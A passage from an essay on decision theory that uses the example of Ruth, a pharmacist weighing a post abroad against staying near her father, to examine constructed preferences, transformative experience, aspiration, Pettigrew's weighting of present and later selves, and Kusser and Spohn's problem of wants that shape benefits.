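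Evidence on the other side comes from *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causally Related to Economic Choices* (2020), in which Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues reported that stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices changed what they chose. Activity there therefore seems to help produce choices, at least when a well-trained monkey chooses between two drinks. This falls far short of showing that a person has a stored value for spending three years abroad.

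The dispute matters more to realists about utility than to formalists. A formalist needs only preferences that fit a function, whatever goes on in the brain. If Hayden and Niv are right, a realist can't assume that Ruth has a number for each option in her head. She could still have and discover lasting dispositions, such as a tendency to be miserable among strangers.

### Welfare without true preferences

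Economists who want to know whether a policy makes people better off usually assume that each person has "true preferences", which her choices reveal. Douglas Bernheim argues that they don't need this assumption. He finds it more plausible that people combine the different parts of their experience only when they have a reason to. At any moment he may be worried about money, pleased by a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. If someone asks, he has to weigh these feelings, and he may weigh them differently on another occasion. Bernheim is relying on introspection here, but his account fits the experiments on constructed preference.

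Bernheim still thinks that economists should defer to people's judgements, except where these rest on a misunderstanding. He imagines Norma, who prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She has to pick a red box or a yellow box without looking inside. There are apples in the red box and pears in the yellow one, but she picks the yellow one because she wrongly remembers putting bananas in that category of box, that is, she misremembers what it holds. An economist can disregard this choice because it rests on a false memory, without questioning her taste in fruit or knowing whether she has a complete set of true preferences.

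Once the economist has removed such mistakes, the remaining choices may still conflict, and Bernheim leaves that conflict unresolved. If the lowest price someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5, depending on how the question is put, then owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her, and there may be no more exact answer. Similarly, suppose the extra salary Ruth would want for leaving her father varies from $10,000 to $40,000 a year, depending on how her sister or an analyst asked. Bernheim's approach implies that the post would be better for her than staying if it paid an extra $50,000, and worse if it paid an extra $5,000. It wouldn't rank the post with an extra $20,000 against staying.

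This approach acknowledges that preferences can be constructed, and the economist doesn't have to decide which of Ruth's answers is the true one. But Ruth may want to exclude some of them herself. She might have asked for $40,000 because her sister's question made her feel guilty, even though she understood what she was being offered. Bernheim's test gives no reason to discard that answer, because she made no mistake about the facts, so she would have to decide for herself whether her guilt should count.

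## By which values should reflection be judged?

To decide whether her guilt should count, Ruth has to judge it by something else she values, and that may also change as she thinks. Suppose she now rates the post at 30 and staying at 50. She expects that after a month of reflection she would care more about adventure and mind less about being far from her father, so she would rate the post at 90, still rate staying at 50, and take the post. Reflecting would then lose her 20 by her present values, from 50 to 30, but gain her 40 by her later ones, from 50 to 90. She needs a utility function to work out whether reflecting is worthwhile, and she would reach opposite conclusions using her present one and her later one.

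If she uses her present utility function, any change of values that leads her to a different choice looks like a loss, so she could hardly ever justify reflecting in a way that might change what she cares about. If she uses the later one, she needs a reason to defer now to a later self whose priorities she doesn't share. Asking which choice she would be glad of doesn't help, because she will stay and go on preferring to stay if she doesn't reflect, but will go and be glad she went if she does.

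### When it makes sense to defer to one's later values

This dilemma doesn't arise in the learning and refinement models, because they assume Ruth's later valuation is better informed than her present one. Under the reflection principle, she also couldn't rate the post at 30 if she were sure she would later rate it at 90. London and Mohseni treat experiences that transform a person's preferences as a separate problem from the one they solve.

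The reflection principle doesn't justify deference on its own. A pill could satisfy it while changing Ruth's tastes at random and teaching her nothing about herself or the world. Suppose the pill is equally likely to raise her rating of the post to 60 or lower it to 0, so her expected rating is still 30. If her later ratings are authoritative, the pill looks worth taking, because half the time she will take a post worth 60 and half the time she will stay and get 50, for an average of 55. By her present values, the same choices average 40, because the post is worth only 30.

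Hardly anyone would take the pill to gain those 5 units. The same calculation makes sense for reflection only if Ruth learns something by reflecting. People often can't tell whether a coming change in their values will be more like learning or like the pill. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly by looking at decisions that people expect will change them.

### Decisions that change the person who makes them

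In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, Edna Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She thinks decision theory has trouble with very small decisions, such as taking one of several identical sweets from a bowl, and with very big ones. Someone who makes the kind of big decision she calls *opting* knows in advance that it is likely to transform their beliefs and utilities, and that they can't reverse it. Afterwards, the rejected option keeps a "shadow presence", and the person may measure the success of the life they chose against it.

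Ruth's decision could fit this description. Three years abroad might change what she cares about, and if her father died while she was away, she couldn't get back the time she had missed with him. If she stayed, she might always compare her life with the one she turned down.

We assess a person's choices by their beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls their *rationality base*. A person who opts exchanges one base for another. When someone revises a few probabilities or utilities, decision theorists can often calculate how the rest should change. But opting may also change how a person divides up the world, what they notice and what they treat as evidence. Ullmann-Margalit compares this to a picture in which figure and background suddenly switch. Ruth would know that such a change was coming but not what it would be like, and would have to choose from within what Ullmann-Margalit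 calls "the prison of his present rationality base".

Ullmann-Margalit concludes that nobody can opt rationally in the sense of choosing the best option. She doesn't think that people who opt are therefore mad, and she leaves open whether they can at least choose reasonably. She suggests breaking the decision into smaller, reversible steps. In one of her examples, which is close to Ruth's case, someone offered an academic chair in an unfamiliar country might first teach there for a term, then spend a year there with their family, and only then decide whether to stay.

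This is sensible advice, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. Ruth would judge each step by the values she had at the time, and those values might shift a little with every step. She could end up with a life she would have rejected at the beginning, although every step looked good to her when she took it. Ullmann-Margalit describes something similar, called *drifting*, in which people make a series of small decisions and see only in retrospect that they have settled the course of their lives. Someone who takes small steps deliberately at least knows what is at stake, and can stop to compare her present values with her earlier ones. But if they differ, she still has to decide which to trust.

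In *Big Decisions*, a later version of the essay, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having them. Eventually he had a child and became boring in the same way, but he was happy. He hadn't wanted the preferences of the person he would become, but once he had them, he approved of them. Ullmann-Margalit asks whether he chose rightly, and on behalf of which self, earlier or later, anyone could answer.

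### Not knowing what a new life will be like

L. A. Paul gave the problem its best-known form in *Transformative Experience* (2014). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that an experience transforms someone *epistemically* if she couldn't have known what it was like without having it. It transforms her *personally* if it changes things such as her core preferences and goals. A first taste of Vegemite probably transforms people only epistemically, but Paul thinks becoming a parent transforms them in both ways.

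If living abroad would transform Ruth epistemically, she can't work out its utility by imagining it. Pettigrew replies that she can treat her utility for it as another thing she is uncertain about, much as in the learning model. She only needs to know how likely she is to rate the experience at 90, 60 or 20, and she could find this out from other people without knowing what the experience is like. If 70 per cent of pharmacists who had moved abroad rated the move highly, and she knew of no relevant difference between them and herself, she could assign a probability of 0.7 to rating it highly too.

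Paul objects that choosing in this way is inauthentic, like following a moral code that one doesn't accept. Pettigrew answers that Ruth would be using other people as evidence about herself, not obeying them. If she learned that these pharmacists had completely different tastes from hers in everything else, she would stop relying on the 70 per cent figure. Someone who merely deferred to the majority would have no reason to stop. This seems right, but Ruth needs to know which group to compare herself with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss argues that people can't know such probabilities unless they can rule out belonging to an exceptional group. For example, perhaps only 30 per cent of the pharmacists who left an elderly parent behind were glad to have moved.

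Other philosophers doubt that people are so ignorant beforehand. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. Amy Kind thinks the difficulty is a matter of degree, and that someone with a good imagination could build on babysitting to imagine being a parent. Nomy Arpaly is less optimistic. She points out that people often overlook details, and that they trust their imaginations so much that they ignore what others tell them. Ruth could take this as a reason to rely less on her own idea of living abroad and more on people who have done it.

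But none of these replies deals with the change in Ruth's values. The pharmacists who moved abroad rate their lives by the values they have now. If most of them rate the move at 90, Ruth learns that she would probably come to rate it that highly too, but she already expected that. People who stayed at home might be just as pleased with their own choices.

### Working towards a value one doesn't fully grasp

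People sometimes change their values on purpose and can say why. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), considers a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The music alone may not hold her attention yet, so she may have to promise herself a good grade or a treat to keep listening. But she isn't taking the class just for the grade. She believes that the music has a value she can't yet see properly, and she expects to understand later why it was worth the effort. Callard calls such reasons *proleptic*, meaning that the person acts on them expecting to grasp the value more fully later.

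An aspirant like this student can answer the dilemma by saying that she defers to her later valuation because she already regards her present one as defective and is trying to replace it. Her case also shows that the learning model is too simple. According to that model, if she expects the music to be worth 70 to her after the class, and thinks she will then be a better judge, she should value it at 70 now. She may well believe it is worth 70. But if valuing it involves enjoying it and wanting to hear more, she can't yet value it that much, because she can't acquire that enjoyment and desire just by changing her mind.

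People can aspire to the wrong things. A cult recruit, like the music student, may regard his present understanding as defective and expect to see the truth later. The student can partly check her progress, since she may begin to hear things in the music that she had missed and find that other listeners hear them too. But the recruit may have similar experiences, especially if he spends all his time with other members. Aspiring to a value gives someone a reason to defer to her later self, but the reason is only as good as her grounds for thinking the value is real.

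Ruth may be an aspirant in one respect and not in another. She has long wanted to become someone who is at home in another country, so she would welcome learning to appreciate life there, but she does not want to mind less about her father's loneliness. Both changes would raise her rating of the post, but she has a reason to defer only to the first. Suppose 25 of the 60 extra units come from appreciating life abroad and 35 from minding less about her father's loneliness. If she counts only the change she welcomes, the post is worth 55, and she should go. If that change accounted for only 10 units, the post would be worth 40, and she should stay.

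Many people probably think about such decisions this way, and it spares them from having to accept or reject a later self as a whole. But Ruth has to predict the two changes separately, and she uses her present values to decide which to welcome. The later Ruth might say that she still cared about her father and had only stopped feeling guilty about him.

### Giving weight to both selves

Pettigrew proposes a compromise between present and later values. He calls the function that measures how much a person values outcomes at a given time her *local* utility function. To make a decision, she uses a *global* utility function, which combines the local ones:

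U(outcome) = β₁·u₁(outcome) + β₂·u₂(outcome) + …

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the local utility functions she would have at different times in her life if that outcome came about. The weights β₁, β₂ and so on determine how much each counts. They can't be negative, but she can set some of them to zero.

Let *w* be the weight of Ruth's present self and 1 − *w* the weight of the self who moves. The post is worth 30*w* + 90(1 − *w*), or 90 − 60*w*, and staying is worth 50 whatever the weights. Moving is better only if *w* is below 2/3. With equal weights, the post is worth 60 and she should move. If her present self gets three quarters of the weight, the post is worth 45 and she should stay.

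As with other averages over utility functions, the result depends on the scale. If we halved the distances on the later self's scale but still assigned 50 to staying, moving would have the higher average only if *w* was below 1/2.

Even with a common scale, Ruth needs to know what *w* should be. Giving all the weight to her present self can be foolish. In an example from a post on the Oxford University Press blog, someone who loves Disney World can buy a year's pass that becomes valid when he turns 80. He would waste his money if he ignored what he will enjoy at that age. But giving all the weight to a later self can be just as bad. The same person wants to make a will that can't be changed and that leaves everything to a health charity. He expects to move to the political right as he ages, and he abhors the views he may come to hold. It would be odd if those views had to decide where his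 money goes.

The difference may be that his taste in theme parks matters only because of what he will enjoy, whereas his will expresses a conviction about what is worth doing in the world. If so, how much weight a value should get depends on what kind of value it is as well as whose it is. Ruth's decision involves both kinds, since she wants to know how much she would enjoy life abroad and what she owes her father.

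Pettigrew considers giving a later self less weight the more her values differ from one's present ones. This handles the will, but he worries that it makes people parochial. Suppose Ruth's present self has a weight of 1, and a later self who rates the post *d* units higher has a weight of 1/(1 + *d*/20), with both weights then scaled to add up to 1. A later self who rates the post at 90 gets a quarter of the present self's weight, so the post is worth 42. If she would rate it at 150, her weight falls to a seventh of the present self's, and the post is worth 45. The post's value never reaches 50, however much Ruth would come to love living abroad. A gentler rule could let a large enough change in her values settle the choice, but it would still give the least weight to the later selves whose values differed most from her present ones.

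Alternatively, every month of her life could count equally. If she has one month before she leaves and 36 months abroad, her present self gets only 1/37 of the weight and the post is worth about 88. But then almost any lasting change in her values would be justified by the values it produced, even if a pill caused the change.

Past selves could count as well, since Pettigrew's formula covers every time in a person's life. With a weight of 0.7 on Ruth's present self and 0.3 on her later one, the post is worth 48 and she should stay. If we give a fifth of the total weight to her thirty-year-old self, who would have rated the post at 80, and divide the rest in the same proportions as before, the post is worth 54.4 and she should go. Someone might object that the wish to live abroad is left over from another time in her life, or might defend counting it because people owe something to their former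 hopes.

Ruth might use second-order preferences to set the weights, but Pettigrew replies that these are likely to change along with her other preferences. A person who now values her friends above her family may also approve of doing so, and may approve of the opposite once she has a child. If she needs third-order preferences to choose between her second-order ones, those can change too.

Pettigrew says his framework mainly lets philosophers pose this problem precisely, and he doesn't claim to have solved it. The framework is still useful, because Ruth now knows she doesn't need an exact weight for her present self. If she is confident that the weight should be less than half, or more than three quarters, the answer is clear. But she chooses the weights now, so her present values influence the result even if she gives them little weight in the formula.

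### Deciding how long to decide

Ruth faces another regress before she begins to reflect. She wants to reflect for as long as it is worthwhile, but working out how long that is also takes effort. She could first consider how much effort to spend on working that out, but that would take effort too. The economists Barton Lipman and John Conlisk both discussed this problem in the 1990s.

Ergin and Sarver describe this regress using their own model. Choosing how much to contemplate is harder than picking the best option on a menu, and a person might also be unsure how likely her tastes are or how much effort contemplation takes. We could let her spend effort learning these things, but then she would face an even harder problem. If we doubt that she can solve the simplest problem perfectly, we have no better reason to assume that she can solve the harder ones.

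They answer that if a person's choices among menus satisfy their axioms, she behaves *as if* she had found the best contemplation strategy, whatever went on in her mind. They cite Lipman's point that such a model only represents what a person does, so it makes no sense to doubt that she could find the best strategy. They add that we can rewrite any problem higher in the series as a single choice of how to contemplate. An observer who sees only her choices among menus therefore can't tell how many levels of deliberation she went through.

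This is a good answer for an economist who wants to describe Ruth's behaviour, if her choices satisfy the axioms. It doesn't help Ruth, who hasn't chosen yet and wants to know when to stop thinking. She would do better to notice that less may be at stake at each level. In the earlier example, a week of thought left her with 52.5 and complete reflection with 52. Choosing correctly between them was worth only half a unit, so she would have been foolish to spend more effort than that on the choice.

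She knew this only because we had given her the figures. In real life, she would have to estimate them. She might give herself until Friday because a few days have usually been enough. A rule of thumb like this ends the regress without an optimal solution. But to say that a few days were enough, she has to judge how her earlier decisions turned out, and she will judge them by the values she has now.

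### When wanting something changes how good it will be

Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, argue that Ruth may be unable to calculate an expected utility for the post even if she ignores her later values and takes no time to think. A person normally starts with the things she wants for their own sake and works back to the acts that might bring them about. If Ruth wants to save money, she can work out how much the post would help and value it accordingly. How much she wants the post doesn't affect her savings, except by making her more likely to take it.

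Ruth's own feelings are different because they may depend on what she wants. Kusser and Spohn describe a woman who is miserable when she becomes pregnant and happy when it happens again two years later, because by then she wants a baby. Similarly, if Ruth wants to be content, she needs to know how likely she is to be content abroad. But that may depend on how much she wants to be there, which is what she was trying to work out. Kusser and Spohn trace the point back to Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, who argued that people can't pursue happiness unless they already want particular things.

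Suppose Ruth cares only about being content, which is worth 100 to her, while being discontented is worth 0. If her desire for the post has a strength below 50, she has a 0.2 chance of being content there. If her desire is stronger than that, she will make more effort to settle in, and the chance is 0.8.

| How much she wants the post | Her chance of being content | What the post is then worth |
|---|---|---|
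| 20 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 80 |

The strength of her desire for the post matches what she can expect from it at 20 and at 80, but not at 40 or 60. If staying is worth 50, she should stay at 20 and go at 80, and the calculation doesn't determine which of these two desires she should have.

In other cases, no value matches. Some people enjoy things only when they don't want them strongly. If Ruth were like this, her chance of being content might be 0.8 with a weak desire and 0.2 with a strong one. She would then have reason to expect 80 if her desire were 20, and 20 if it were 80.

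She can't avoid the problem by assigning probabilities to how much she wants the post. If she gave even odds to utilities of 20 and 80, the post's expected utility would be 50. She would then know that she should want it at 50, which contradicts her original odds. Kusser and Spohn point out that the problem can affect anyone who wants some of her own states of mind for their own sake, even if she wants other things as well. It is therefore not limited to hedonists, who think that people want only pleasure.

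*The mutual determination of wants and benefits* (Broome 1994), a reply, argues that decision theory can easily cope with this situation. On the formalist reading, at least, the situation poses little difficulty, because the theory requires only that Ruth's preferences fit together, and they do at both 20 and 80. Kusser and Spohn have shown that her desire for contentment doesn't always determine how much she should want the post. This is a serious difficulty for someone who expected to derive all her other utilities from a few basic ones, but it doesn't make expected-utility theory inconsistent.

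Kusser and Spohn suggest that desires like Ruth's should be in *equilibrium*, meaning how much she wants something should match the satisfaction she can expect from it, given that she wants it that much. They consider advising people to adopt the highest equilibrium, which for Ruth would be 80. This is much like choosing a worldview for the utility it will bring. But they doubt anyone could follow this advice. People rarely know how satisfying an unfamiliar life would be, let alone how satisfying it would be if they wanted it more. They also can't acquire a desire just by deciding to.

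They therefore offer the equation as an account of how desires should change with experience, not as a method for making decisions. Someone whose love has worn out, or who no longer gets a thrill from rock and roll, is out of equilibrium and has reason to change what she wants. She can therefore criticise her desires by her own standards. But the account gives her no guidance on where to look for a new equilibrium. If Ruth found two, she might reasonably prefer the less satisfying one, because in the other she would be content only because she cared less about her father.
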